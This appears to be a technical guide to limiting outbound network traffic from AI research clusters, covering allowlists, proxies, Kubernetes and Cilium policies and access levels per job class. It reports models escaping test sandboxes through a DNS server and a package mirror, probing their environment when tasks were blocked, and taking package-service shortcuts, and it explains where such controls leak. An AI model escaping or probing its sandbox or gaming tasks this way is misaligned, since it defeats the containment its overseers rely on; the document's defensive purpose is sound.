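# Restricting outbound network access from AI research clusters, and keeping the list of permitted destinations from growing

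## Why research clusters restrict outbound traffic

An AI research cluster is a large group of networked computers, run as one system, on which a laboratory trains and tests its models. The jobs that researchers run there regularly need software packages, source code, datasets and other people's models from the internet. The same machines hold the laboratory's own models, which are among its most valuable files. Egress is the traffic that leaves a cluster for outside systems. To restrict it, a laboratory keeps an allowlist of the outside systems its jobs may contact and blocks traffic to all others.

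Firewalls have worked this way for decades. The arrangement is awkward in an AI laboratory because researchers' needs change from week to week and many of the sites they need accept uploads as well as downloads.

### What a thief would take, and how it would leave

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding with billions of these numbers, and anyone who has them and a description of the network's structure can run the model. OpenAI's post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". These files are as easy to copy as any other large files. A thief who copies them avoids the work of producing them, which *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights lie in a graphics processor's memory, says takes months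 of engineering, large curated datasets and computing budgets in the millions of dollars.

The owner cannot undo the theft either, because seizing one copy leaves any others in place. The nearest evidence comes from developers who publish their weights on purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on these open-weight models, says that nobody can recall them after release and that users can get round their built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new examples). A stolen copy would be in the same position, except that the developer might not know who had it. A company that keeps its weights private and serves the model over the internet can still close a customer's account, change the safeguards or withdraw the model.

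Some secrets can be kept offline. OpenAI gives the examples of cryptocurrency "cold wallets" and the root certificate authorities that underpin trust in websites. Model weights are harder to keep offline because researchers have to load them onto research machines in decrypted form to train and study them. The weights therefore need protection while they are in use and within reach of many people and programs.

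A thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which covers catching such theft at the servers that answer users' queries, excludes several routes from its method, including upload through a developer's laptop and physical theft of the machine. Locked doors and rules about laptops deal with those. Theft over the network requires a path from the machine that holds the file to one the thief can read from, and fails without it. It makes little difference whether the attempt comes from an outsider with a stolen password, an employee, a tampered software package, or a model running code that it wrote itself.

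The same paper lists the size of weights among the defender's advantages. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to send over a link of one gigabit per second. That is long enough for someone monitoring the link to notice. Size does not protect the laboratory's other secrets in this way. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) names "algorithmic secrets" alongside weights as things to protect, and a text file that explains a training method may be only a few kilobytes long, which the same link would send almost instantly.

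### One download, step by step

Suppose a job needs NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The researcher's script runs pip, Python's package installer, which downloads packages from the Python Package Index at pypi.org.

1. **Name lookup.** Networks route traffic by numeric address, so pip first needs the address that belongs to pypi.org. It sends the name to a DNS resolver, a server that looks names up in the internet's directory (the Domain Name System) and returns one or more numeric addresses.
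2. **Connection.** The job's machine opens a connection to one of those addresses on port 443, the port number that encrypted web traffic conventionally uses. The packets so far carry addresses and port numbers but no names.
3. **Encryption.** The two ends set up TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https". The job's opening message normally includes the name of the site it wants, in readable form, because one address often serves many sites and the server has to know which site's certificate to present. This field is the server name indication, or SNI. TLS then encrypts the rest of the conversation.
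4. **Request.** Inside the encrypted connection, pip sends a request made up of a method and a path. The method is GET, which asks for something. The path is /simple/numpy/, which identifies what pip wants.

The reply is a page of links to NumPy's files, which are on a different host, files.pythonhosted.org, so pip repeats the whole sequence with that name. If the allowlist contained only pypi.org, the installation would start and then fail. Researchers often find out that an allowlist exists through failures like this.

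An upload goes through the same four steps. The last step distinguishes it, because the method is usually POST or PUT and most of the bytes travel outward. Most devices along the way can't read that step.

| Control | Visible to it | Hidden from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firewall | Addresses, ports, bytes in each direction; on many products also the SNI | Path, method, contents |
| DNS resolver | The name, and which machine looked it up | Whether a connection followed, and everything sent over it |
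| Proxy, no decryption | Destination name and port, timing, bytes in each direction | Path, method, contents |
| Proxy with TLS interception | All of the above, plus path, method and contents | Anything the job encrypted separately before sending |

A firewall passes or drops traffic according to rules, and the simplest rules list numeric addresses. These work well for a laboratory's own servers, whose addresses don't change, but poorly for public websites. A website's address changes, and it may share that address with thousands of unrelated sites at a large hosting company, so a rule that permits one of them permits them all. Administrators therefore prefer rules that permit a destination by its domain name. Some firewalls apply these rules by reading the SNI, the server name that the client sends when it opens an encrypted connection. The SNI is not fully reliable, because the client's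 own software fills it in and a newer extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the real name where both ends support it.

A DNS resolver can refuse to look up names that are not on the permitted list. This stops ordinary software that relies on DNS, but not connections made directly to a numeric address, so other controls are needed too. The resolver also needs protection, because one that serves the cluster usually has some contact with the outside. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that on 20 September 2026 an in-house OpenAI model got online during a training run through a badly configured DNS server, and that the company then paused its top training work for 11 days.

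An egress proxy is a server through which outbound requests must pass. A job's software sends the proxy a hostname and port. The proxy checks the hostname against the allowlist, does the DNS lookup itself, and either opens the connection or refuses it. Once the connection is open, the proxy relays encrypted bytes it cannot read. To apply rules about paths and methods, the laboratory has to add TLS interception, in which the proxy decrypts the traffic, checks the request, and encrypts it again before forwarding it. This works only if the job's software trusts a certificate the laboratory has issued for this purpose.

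### Pods and default deny

A single firewall at the edge of a cluster applies the same rules to all the jobs that share the machines behind it, even though their needs differ. One job may need to install packages while another, which holds the model weights, needs no outside access. Treating them differently requires setting rules for each job.

Most of the tools for restricting outbound traffic come from Kubernetes, an open-source system that decides which programs run on which machines and restarts them when they fail. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that it ran its research workloads on Kubernetes in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A researcher packages a program and the libraries it needs in a container, which runs separately from other containers but shares the core of the machine's operating system with them. Kubernetes groups one or more containers into a pod, gives the pod its own network address,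 and picks a machine for it. If the pod fails, its replacement may start on another machine with a different address. A rule written for the old address would then have no effect or, worse, would apply to whichever pod gets that address next.

A network policy is a Kubernetes object that specifies which connections a group of pods may make or receive. It selects the pods by label (for instance, everything marked as a training job). Until someone writes a policy, a pod may contact anything the underlying network can reach.

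Under default deny, a rule blocks all traffic that the administrators have not expressly permitted, and the allowlist holds the permissions. A blocklist of known bad destinations would instead require the laboratory to predict every server a thief might use, and a thief can rent a new one in minutes. An omission from an allowlist also gets reported, because it breaks somebody's job, while an omission from a blocklist leaves a hole that nobody notices. This is an advantage for security, but it also means that nearly all the complaints put pressure on administrators to lengthen the list.

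### What the list decides

An allowlist blocks connections to servers that aren't on it. If a tampered package gets into a job and tries to send the job's passwords to a machine its author controls, the connection fails, and the attempt leaves a record if the laboratory keeps logs. An intruder who has taken over a pod can't copy files to a rented server or fetch more tools from one. Much ordinary malware relies on reaching its operator, so blocking that connection is enough to foil the attack.

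The list limits which hosts a job can reach, but not what the job sends to them. Anyone can open an account on a well-known code-hosting site, and the site uses the same domain name for downloads and uploads. Approving the site so that researchers can read public code therefore also allows uploads to any account, including a thief's, even though a reputable company owns the site. Code-hosting sites and cloud storage services are both upload-capable destinations.

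A rule based on hostnames can block uploads to a service while allowing its other traffic only if the uploads go to a separate name. The Python Package Index takes package uploads at upload.pypi.org, so an entry for exactly pypi.org doesn't allow package publishing, but a wildcard entry, which covers every name under pypi.org, does. Many services don't use a separate name for uploads.

### OpenAI's policy, as published and as reported

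The clearest public description of such a policy at a leading laboratory is OpenAI's, from June 2024. OpenAI wrote that its research environment had a "deny-by-default egress policy", with network policies that defined how workloads communicated with external services and an allowlist of authorised paths. It kept the list short partly by using private links, which connect a cluster to a cloud service without sending traffic over the internet. The storage that held research weights was also behind private links, and access to it needed approval from more than one person. OpenAI acknowledged that research sometimes makes exceptions "vital", and said that other controls compensate for them. It did not say how long the list was or who approved new entries.

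The policy reached a wider public a year later, in July 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security against corporate espionage, citing several unnamed people close to the company. Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025), which relays the newspaper's story, uses the same phrase, "deny-by-default egress policy", and explains that it blocks internet connections unless they are specifically approved. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) lists the approach among the company's new measures and adds that OpenAI had completely isolated parts of its infrastructure from outside networks.

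The policy was not new, since OpenAI had published it thirteen months earlier. The newspaper's sources may have meant a stricter version, or the same rule applied to more systems; this is unclear from the retellings. The retellings do link the urgency to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a rival model in January 2025 and that OpenAI suspected of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. According to Cryptopolitan, OpenAI said that no single incident had prompted the changes. Even if DeepSeek did prompt them, egress rules on a research cluster would not have prevented distillation, because it uses the answers a public product gives its users and doesn't involve transferring any weights.

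### The cost of a short list

Blocking a host can stop an experiment. A job may fail in its first minute because it can't install a package, or train for three days and then fail when it tries to fetch the dataset for its final test. Permitting a host opens another route out of the cluster for every job that the allowlist entry covers, for as long as the entry stands. Researchers notice a failed job the same afternoon, but nobody notices the added risk until something goes wrong, so the case for permitting a particular host tends to sound stronger.

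OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests how large the first cost can be. In July its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, connects this incident to the company's subsequent pause in some training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused the use of frontier models on its research clusters in any run that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Meeting the new isolation and security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August a significant number of workloads for OpenAI's most capable model were still waiting.

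In October OpenAI went further and removed live web access from all training of its most advanced models, which now search and browse a cached copy of the web. OpenAI now holds that frontier training should happen offline, but Constantin reports that complete isolation is not yet possible. Tests still need some outside connections to run and to let staff monitor them, so OpenAI still has to choose and guard those connections.

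## Deciding what each kind of job may reach

The outside connections a laboratory should permit differ from job to job. It is better to start by recording what jobs contact now, and then set a rule for each class of job, than to choose destinations from memory. Administrators who work from memory forget the second hostname that a package download uses, and they permit a whole domain because nobody knows which part of it a job uses.

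### Taking an inventory

Administrators can gather the record in audit mode, which logs connections the rules would refuse but lets them through. With an empty allowlist, audit mode logs every outside connection. Each entry should include the hostname, port, time, bytes sent and received, and the label of the job that made the connection. Without the label, administrators can only build one list for the whole cluster, so a job that needs two hosts can reach the same forty as every other job.

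A proxy that decrypts traffic can log more. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, runs its tests on a platform called Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a proxy on Hawk that logs each request's method, host, path and status code, and the rule that allowed it. An administrator can use the paths to see how many repositories jobs use on a code host. The log can lose records, though, so a job may have contacted a host that doesn't appear in it.

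Administrators can also block everything and add hosts as jobs fail. In the University of Cambridge's *Using Docker sbx for Claude Code*, a tutorial on running a coding agent in an isolated virtual machine, the reader watches the network policy block a request and then allows the domains the work needs. This is quick for one person at a laptop, but on a shared cluster somebody's job would have to fail to reveal each missing host.

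Audit mode avoids those failures only if it runs for long enough. If a class of jobs contacts a host about once every T days, at irregular times, the chance that W days of logging will miss it is roughly e^(−W/T). Two weeks of logging would have about a 63% chance of missing a host used once a month. Ninety days would reduce that chance to 5%, but would still have a 37% chance of missing a host used once a quarter. Missing a rarely used host often causes serious trouble, because such hosts include the benchmark that a job downloads after days of training and the backup server that it tries when the usual one is down.

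Logging for longer also has a drawback, because audit mode blocks nothing. A reasonable compromise is to enforce the rules early on short, cheap jobs and leave long ones in audit mode for at least one complete run. Administrators can also find rare hosts by reading the jobs' configuration files and package lists. They should make at least one trial run on a clean machine, because a machine that downloaded a package last month may still have it on disk and not contact the host.

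Even a complete list goes out of date when software changes. In the forum thread *How to get a list of all Huggingface download redirections to whitelist?*, someone from Hugging Face announced a faster download client and said its users would have to permit two more hosts. A routine upgrade like this can break a job whose own code hasn't changed.

The log also includes connections that jobs make but don't need. *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations*, the software company Cloudera's instructions to its customers, lists an NVIDIA server for telemetry (automatic reports on how software is running). An administrator could leave such a host out and see whether anything breaks.

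Logs are an even worse guide for jobs that run code written by a model. DeepSeek trains its models on a platform of sandboxes, isolated environments for running untrusted code. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, report that models looked for reachable package mirrors and used package services to find existing versions of programs they were supposed to write themselves. An allowlist copied from those logs would permanently allow these shortcuts. The list for such a job should come from the task's definition, which means someone has to decide what a fair attempt requires.

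Blocking a host that a task requires can make the job fail, and it can also lead a model to look for a way around the restrictions. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a training task from May 2026 in which a model had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The network rules blocked Google Drive, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After working at it for a long time, the model tried to break through one of the few services it could reach. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when tools or internet access they expected were missing, and that training sometimes rewarded this probing. Before blocking a host, someone should check that the files a task needs are available inside the cluster.

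### A fine-tuning job, host by host

A job that fine-tunes a public model needs Python packages, a container image, the base model, a dataset, a code repository and an experiment tracker (a service that records the settings and results of each run so that researchers can compare them). If the job uses common public services for all six, its list of permitted destinations looks like this.

| Need | Hostnames | Purpose |
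| --- | --- | --- |
| Python packages | pypi.org | Index of packages and versions |
| | files.pythonhosted.org | The package files |
| Container image | ghcr.io | GitHub's store of container images |
| Base model and dataset | huggingface.co | File details, permissions, redirects and access tokens |
| | cas-server.xethub.hf.co, cas-server.xethub-eu.hf.co | Instructions for rebuilding a file from stored pieces |
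| | transfer.xethub.hf.co, transfer.xethub-eu.hf.co | The pieces themselves |
| | us.aws.cdn.hf.co, us.gcp.cdn.hf.co | Regional delivery of large files |
| | cdn-lfs-us-1.hf.co, cdn-lfs-eu-1.hf.co | Regional delivery, from Hugging Face's older storage system |
| Code repository | github.com | Copying a repository with git |
| | codeload.github.com | Repositories as compressed archives |
| | objects.githubusercontent.com, release-assets.githubusercontent.com | Files attached to software releases |
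| Experiment tracker | api.wandb.ai | Receives results for Weights & Biases, a popular tracker |

Meeting the six needs takes seventeen hostnames, and some jobs require more. Cloudera's *AMPs in airgapped environment with Proxy*, a list for the company's ready-made machine-learning projects, adds download.pytorch.org, which serves builds of the PyTorch library.

Hugging Face accounts for nine of the seventeen, all from its own table for users behind firewalls, which a reply in the forum thread *Download via Xet* reproduced on 22 July 2026. The user who started the thread had traced real downloads and found five hostnames, only three of which were in the table. The table's other six entries never appeared in the trace. One of the two hostnames missing from the table was cas-bridge.xethub.hf.co, which Hugging Face staff had recommended in 2025 and the company removed from its documentation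 six days before the reply. According to the reply, different networks may receive different download hosts, so a successful trace from one machine can't show that a list is complete.

GitHub supplies a list of its domain names through its API but warns that the list "is not intended to be comprehensive". Palo Alto Networks, a firewall maker, publishes a list of individual GitHub hostnames, which includes the table's separate hosts for archives, release files and container images. A job that only clones a public repository with git usually doesn't need those separate hosts.

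Lists from other vendors can provide useful hints, but copying them is dangerous. Cloudera's list for its Model Hub still contains the retired cas-bridge name. It also permits every name under cloudfront.net, a domain that Amazon's content delivery network provides to its customers. Cloudera's list for machine-learning projects permits s3.amazonaws.com and every name under storage.googleapis.com, and anyone can rent storage at either. Both pages describe the installations as air-gapped, which normally means they have no outside connection, but these installations reach the internet through a proxy.

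A real download is the way to test the finished list. According to *Download via Xet*, a bare request to a storage host may return an error page even when the host is reachable and working, because the host expects a particular file path or token. If small configuration files arrive but a large model file stalls, the list probably lacks a storage host.

Two of the six needs require separate treatment. One is the container image, which has to arrive before the container exists, so in Kubernetes the machine fetches it, not the pod. The machine therefore needs permission to reach ghcr.io, and the job's own list can omit it.

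The experiment tracker is the only service the job uses throughout the run, and its purpose is to receive data from the cluster. The packages, model, dataset and code are downloads that can finish before training begins. A laboratory can avoid a public tracker by running one internally, or by having the job write its results to disk for another job to upload. W&B's *Private connectivity* describes a third option, in which customers with a dedicated Weights & Biases installation reach it over their cloud provider's private network. Any of these would let the fine-tuning job train without connecting to the public internet.

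### Four levels of access

The strictest level is no network access. On METR's platform, a sandbox can by default reach only the cluster's name-lookup service and the other pods in the same test. A stricter setting blocks those too, for containers that hold hidden answers. Without a network, somebody has to put everything the job needs into its image or onto its disk in advance, which is easy for a benchmark that runs a thousand times but tedious for an experiment that changes every hour.

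A looser level permits internal mirrors, which are servers that fetch and store outside packages, images or models so that jobs don't have to contact the source. The fine-tuning job would then have a few internal addresses instead of the seventeen outside ones, and researchers could still install a new library without asking anyone. But the mirror itself needs an outside connection, so the job's isolation depends on the mirror's security. OpenAI's research sandboxes were using internal mirrors in July 2026, and its models got online by exploiting a flaw in one of them.

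Permitting named hosts gives researchers more freedom, because they can use the original services with little preparation. The risk of uploads remains, and Docker, which makes container software, warns that permitting github.com also lets in anything other users have posted there. In the sandbox for AI agents described in NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, the baseline excludes GitHub, and users must add it themselves. The "restricted" tier adds no outside services to that baseline, while the default tier adds several, including the Python Package Index and Hugging Face. Hugging Face also accepts uploads, so the default tier is less cautious than the exclusion of GitHub might suggest.

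The remaining choice is to vary access over the life of the job, with a connection during setup and none during the run. AutoResearchClaw, a system in which language models plan experiments, write the code, run it and draft a paper, works this way. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, divide each experiment into three phases:

1. The container installs its software packages with the network on.
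2. It fetches its data, still with the network on.
3. Firewall rules cut the network off, and then the experiment script starts.

This is the default policy, called setup_only. Users can instead choose full access, no access, or a policy called pip_only, after Python's package installer. Cutting the connection is meant to stop the experiment from sending results out or downloading ready-made ones. To reduce what setup has to fetch, the image contains more than 80 scientific packages, and three common image datasets are on a read-only disk.

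In the tests of human oversight, 13 runs were still invalid, and 11 of those stopped at the drafting stage because there was no usable result to write about. Liu and colleagues list missing packages, datasets that would not load and overambitious designs among the recurring causes, but do not count the runs for each. Drafting comes five stages after the experiment runs, so a file missing from setup could go unnoticed for most of the process. A short trial run with the network already off would find it sooner.

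AutoResearchClaw applies its firewall rules inside the container where the untrusted code runs, so code that gains control of the container could loosen them. One of the virtual-machine options on METR's platform prevents this by enforcing the rules from outside the machine. The setup phase is also risky, because installing a package can run code written by the package's author. A laboratory that adopts phases should therefore make its own weights available to the job only after the connection has closed.

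DeepSeek's DSec also separates building an environment from using it, on a larger scale, but the separation Huang and colleagues describe doesn't restrict the network. Models build the environments by working in a sandbox, and the platform saves the result as a disk snapshot that later sandboxes start from. Builders and users of an environment have different accounts, and the platform clears build-time leftovers from the disk before saving it, so that a model in training can't find the reference answers.

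DSec controls network access through a separate mechanism. The training software gives each task an allowlist of domains or mirrors, and a small program attached to each sandbox blocks all other traffic. In one example, a sandbox may contact the Python Package Index but not npm, the JavaScript equivalent. The lists can change between stages of a task, so DSec could open the network for setup and close it for the run, although the paper describes no general rule for doing so. A single unit of DSec serves about three million sandboxes a day, too many for anyone to approve lists by hand, so the rules have to come from the task's class.

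### How strict to be

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that a non-profit task force published in March 2026, takes the strictest published position and prohibits external connections altogether. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking organisations. The draft prohibits external connections because it assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend, who could well find an unknown flaw in whatever guards a permitted connection.

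Inside this closed network, the draft puts the most valuable models in "weight enclaves", which are smaller networks with tighter rules. Any job that needs direct access to their weights, including training, fine-tuning and research into how a model works internally, runs in an enclave. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run there. Other experiments, including those that models write and run themselves, run on confined machines in the wider closed network, where code can run without full human review.

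These rules would change the fine-tuning job a great deal if its base model were one of the laboratory's own protected models. Software would screen the packages and dataset for malicious content in a physically separate staging area, and people would review what it flagged. The training script would need a signature before each deployment, and the researcher couldn't debug it interactively in the same environment as the weights. The tracker would have to be internal, and its traffic would count against a limit on how much data may leave the enclave.

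The draft also requires each enclave to be in a single building, with no direct network link to another enclave, so transfers above the limit would travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to spread one training run across several sites. They also concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. An air gap makes it much harder to get weights out, but the laboratory still has to bring in outside data that it cannot fully check.

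OpenAI's plan of August 2026 lets research clusters contact "a tightly controlled set of approved destinations". The restrictions also cover shared services, cloud systems and private links that might offer a way round them. High-risk or untrusted jobs are allowed no internet access, either directly or through another system. If their work requires the web, they may use only a service that holds cached copies of pages. Other research jobs may also use that service, and with case-by-case approval may have it fetch live pages.

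The rule about indirect access comes from the July incident, when jobs with no direct connection reached the internet through a mirror. OpenAI now designs its systems assuming that an attacker or a model may take over any single job, service or machine. It places one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the cluster.

OpenAI's plan burdens researchers less than SL5 would, but the burden is still considerable. Cached pages may be old or incomplete, and a researcher who needs a live page has to wait for a decision. The company also accepts some risk, since every approved destination is a connection that could fail in an unforeseen way. The plan includes monitoring those connections for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic.

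The two positions differ mainly in the assumed attacker and the target date. The SL5 draft describes what a laboratory close to automating its own research might need by 2028 or 2029, and much of it depends on buildings and hardware that take years to prepare. OpenAI was repairing clusters already in use. The July incident supports treating any path to the internet as suspect, however indirect, as the draft does, but it does not show that a student's experiment on a public model needs an enclave. A laboratory can apply something close to the SL5 rules to jobs that access its best models' weights and OpenAI's rules to the rest, provided that the two groups of machines cannot reach each other freely.

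### Matching classes to levels

A job's class should depend on what the job can read and who wrote the code it runs. A job that can read unreleased weights should have no outside connection during the run, however trustworthy its author. The same goes for most jobs that run model-written code, since nobody can predict what the code will try to contact. A job that fine-tunes a public model on secret data belongs in the same class as jobs that can read unreleased weights, because its output will be secret too.

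Training a model to use tools involves both valuable weights and untrusted code, which are best kept on different machines. In DSec, Huang and colleagues put the trusted training servers and the sandboxes that run the model's code on separate networks. The only path between them is through a server that handles all requests to the sandboxes.

A job must not choose its own class. At the strict setting on METR's platform, the configuration for a whole set of tests lists the permitted hosts, and an individual test can tighten the rules but not relax them. Trusted services need a class as well. The program that directs METR's tests has open outbound access because it has to call the models under test and install packages. It never runs the models' commands itself, but a flaw in it would matter more than a flaw in a sandbox with no connection.

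The levels below are a starting point for a laboratory that has mirrors and can change a job's access between setup and run.

| Job class | Access during setup | Access during the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, fine-tuning or studying unreleased weights | Internal mirrors, before the weights are available to the job | None outside; internal tracker |
| Fine-tuning a public model on public data | Internal mirrors, or named hosts where no mirror exists | Experiment tracker only |
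| Running model-written code in a sandbox | None; ready-made image and files | None, or a mirror if the task requires one |
| Testing a model's hacking ability | None; ready-made image and files | None, except targets that the test expressly includes |
| Research that requires the web | Internal mirrors | Cached pages; live fetching by individual approval |
| Interactive prototyping without valuable weights | Internal mirrors | Internal mirrors and a few named hosts |
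| Building images and collecting datasets | Named hosts, on machines that hold no weights | None once the files are saved |
| Trusted programs that direct tests | Internal mirrors | The model service and named internal services |

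## Blocking traffic in Kubernetes and permitting it by name

Job classes have an effect only if the cluster applies different rules to each. Kubernetes does this with network policies, but a standard network policy can identify an outside destination only by its IP address. Some network plugins and the large cloud providers add rules that can permit a destination by name, such as pypi.org. These rules monitor DNS lookups and allow traffic to the addresses returned, which causes most of their faults.

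### How a network policy works

According to the Kubernetes documentation for version 1.35, a pod may make any outbound connection until a network policy selects it and covers egress. After that, the pod may make only the connections that some policy permits.

If several policies select the same pod, Kubernetes combines their permissions. Standard policies have no deny rules, so a strict policy can't override a looser one. Suppose one policy lets training pods reach only an internal mirror, and a researcher adds a second policy permitting every address on port 443. The pods can then reach any website. Anyone who can create policies in a namespace (a named division of a cluster, often one per team) can therefore add to the allowlist without approval. Laboratories should let only the administrators who own the list create policies or change the labels that policies use to select pods.

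Kubernetes stores network policies, but the cluster's network plugin, the software that connects pods to the network, has to enforce them. If the plugin doesn't support network policies, Kubernetes still accepts them without an error and all traffic continues to flow, which is one reason to test with live connections.

Even with a good plugin, network policies usually don't cover pods that use host networking. Such a pod shares its machine's network address instead of having its own, so most plugins can't distinguish its traffic from the machine's and don't apply pod policies to it. This matters in AI clusters because large training jobs sometimes use host networking to get the full speed of the network cards. The *Threat Model* for Cilium, a widely used open-source plugin, adds that Cilium's logs attribute such traffic to the machine and not to a particular job. A laboratory should either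 forbid host networking for research jobs or use a firewall outside Kubernetes to restrict the machines where it is allowed.

A pod may also run unprotected for a while if it starts before the plugin has processed a new policy, so administrators should apply the policy before any job starts. Plugins differ on whether a new policy cuts connections that are already open.

### Default deny and its exceptions

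This policy blocks all outbound connections from the pods in a namespace called `training`:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-egress
  namespace: training
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
```

The empty braces select every pod in the namespace, and the policy permits no outbound traffic because it lists no destinations. Without the last two lines, Kubernetes would apply the policy only to inbound traffic and leave outbound traffic open.

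With this policy alone, almost every job would fail, because it also blocks DNS lookups. A second policy adds the exceptions. This one permits lookups and connections to an egress proxy:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-dns-and-proxy
  namespace: training
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
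        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - protocol: UDP
      port: 53
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 53
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress-proxy
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 3128
```

The first rule permits lookups only to pods that are in the `kube-system` namespace and carry the label `kube-dns`. A dash before `podSelector` would make these conditions alternatives, and the rule would then permit port 53 on every pod in `kube-system`. The proxy's namespace and port are examples.

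Most jobs need a few more exceptions. The pods of a training run that spans several machines have to reach one another, and they usually need internal storage and an internal tracker. The cloud provider may require other exceptions. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, tells customers in *Cilium network policy on CKS* to permit the address range of its platform services, because a default deny otherwise breaks name lookup and administrators' access to the cluster. CoreWeave's clusters also run a different DNS service, `node-local-dns`, so pods there couldn't look up any names under the policy above.

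The standard network policy has no logging, so only the network plugin can record what a default deny would block. Cilium has an audit mode for this. On CoreWeave's clusters, the mode takes effect only after Cilium's agents restart, and reading the setting back doesn't show whether they have restarted. An administrator who skips the restart may believe that the rules only log traffic when they are already blocking it and breaking jobs.

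### The cloud metadata address

A machine rented from a large cloud provider can request information about itself from a metadata service, usually at the address 169.254.169.254. AWS's *Enhance Amazon EKS network security posture with DNS and admin network policies* explains that the reply can include credentials for the cloud account. These credentials belong to the machine, not the job, so they may permit far more than the job needs, such as reading the storage that holds the laboratory's weights. A thief who copied them might also be able to use them from elsewhere.

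The default deny already blocks the metadata address, but a careless policy that permits all addresses would open it again. A ClusterNetworkPolicy can prevent that. This newer Kubernetes object applies across namespaces and can deny traffic as well as permit it. The cluster evaluates rules in the Admin tier before each namespace's policies, and rules in the Baseline tier after them. In AWS's example, an Admin rule denies the metadata address to every namespace, including any created later, and no team's policy can override it. Cilium's own deny rules also take precedence over rules that permit traffic.

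Before adding such a rule, administrators should check how jobs get their cloud credentials. Some providers deliver even a job's own, narrower credentials through the metadata address, so jobs on those providers would lose access to storage.

A deny-all rule in the Baseline tier is also useful because it covers new namespaces that don't have a policy yet. But a team's own policy can override it, so it doesn't remove the need to control who may write policies.

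### Why numeric rules fail for public services

A numeric rule suits the metadata address because that address doesn't change. Public websites do change addresses, and someone has to notice each change and edit the policy. Kubernetes' *NPEP-133*, a proposal to add name-based rules to ClusterNetworkPolicy, also objects that listing a service's many addresses makes a policy long and hard to audit. A reviewer who sees forty addresses can't easily tell which service they belong to or whether a job still needs it.

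An outdated rule can also permit connections to a stranger's server, because when a service gives up an address, its cloud provider may assign that address to another customer. Permitting the provider's whole address range would stop the breakages, but it would also allow connections to every other customer's server in that range.

### A name-based rule in Cilium, step by step

Cilium runs an agent on each machine in the cluster. The following policy lets pods with the label `job-class: setup` install Python packages from the public index:

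```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-python-packages
  namespace: training
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels:
      job-class: setup
  egress:
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        k8s:k8s-app: kube-dns
        k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: kube-system
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - protocol: ANY
        port: "53"
      rules:
        dns:
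        - matchPattern: "*"
  - toFQDNs:
    - matchName: "pypi.org"
    - matchName: "files.pythonhosted.org"
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "443"
        protocol: TCP
```

The first part permits lookups and sends them through Cilium's DNS proxy. The star accepts any name. The second part, `toFQDNs`, permits connections to two named hosts. (FQDN stands for fully qualified domain name, a complete name such as pypi.org.) The second part doesn't work without the first, because Cilium learns the hosts' addresses only by watching lookups. When a job in this class runs pip, the following happens:

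1. Pip sends a lookup for pypi.org to the cluster's DNS service, and Cilium redirects it to a DNS proxy on the same machine.
2. The proxy compares the name with the `dns` rules. It forwards a permitted lookup to the DNS service and answers any other with "refused".
3. When the answer arrives, the proxy records the name, the addresses and the time to live (TTL), which is the number of seconds for which the answer is valid.
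4. The agent finds that pypi.org matches a `toFQDNs` rule and opens each returned address to the pods that the rule selects.
5. Pip receives the answer and connects to one of the addresses on port 443. Cilium checks the address and the port but not the name.
6. When the answer expires, Cilium removes the addresses, unless a pod still has a connection open to them.

Pip then repeats the process for files.pythonhosted.org.

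Cilium may keep an address open after the DNS answer that permitted it expires. Its code documentation gives a default minimum lifetime of one hour, which administrators can change, so an answer valid for 60 seconds may keep an address open for an hour. An address with a live connection stays open longer. Cilium detects that the connection has ended through a cleanup process, which runs at intervals varying from 30 seconds to 12 hours.

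The agent also pools the answers it collects from all the pods on its machine. If two pods have a rule for pypi.org and one of them looks it up, the agent lets both connect to the resulting addresses. A program that saves an address and reconnects without a lookup may therefore work on a busy machine and fail on a quiet one.

The method depends on correct DNS answers. A DNS server controlled by an attacker could return the attacker's address for pypi.org, and Cilium would allow traffic to that address. Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* strongly recommends intercepting only lookups sent to the cluster's own DNS service, as the policy above does.

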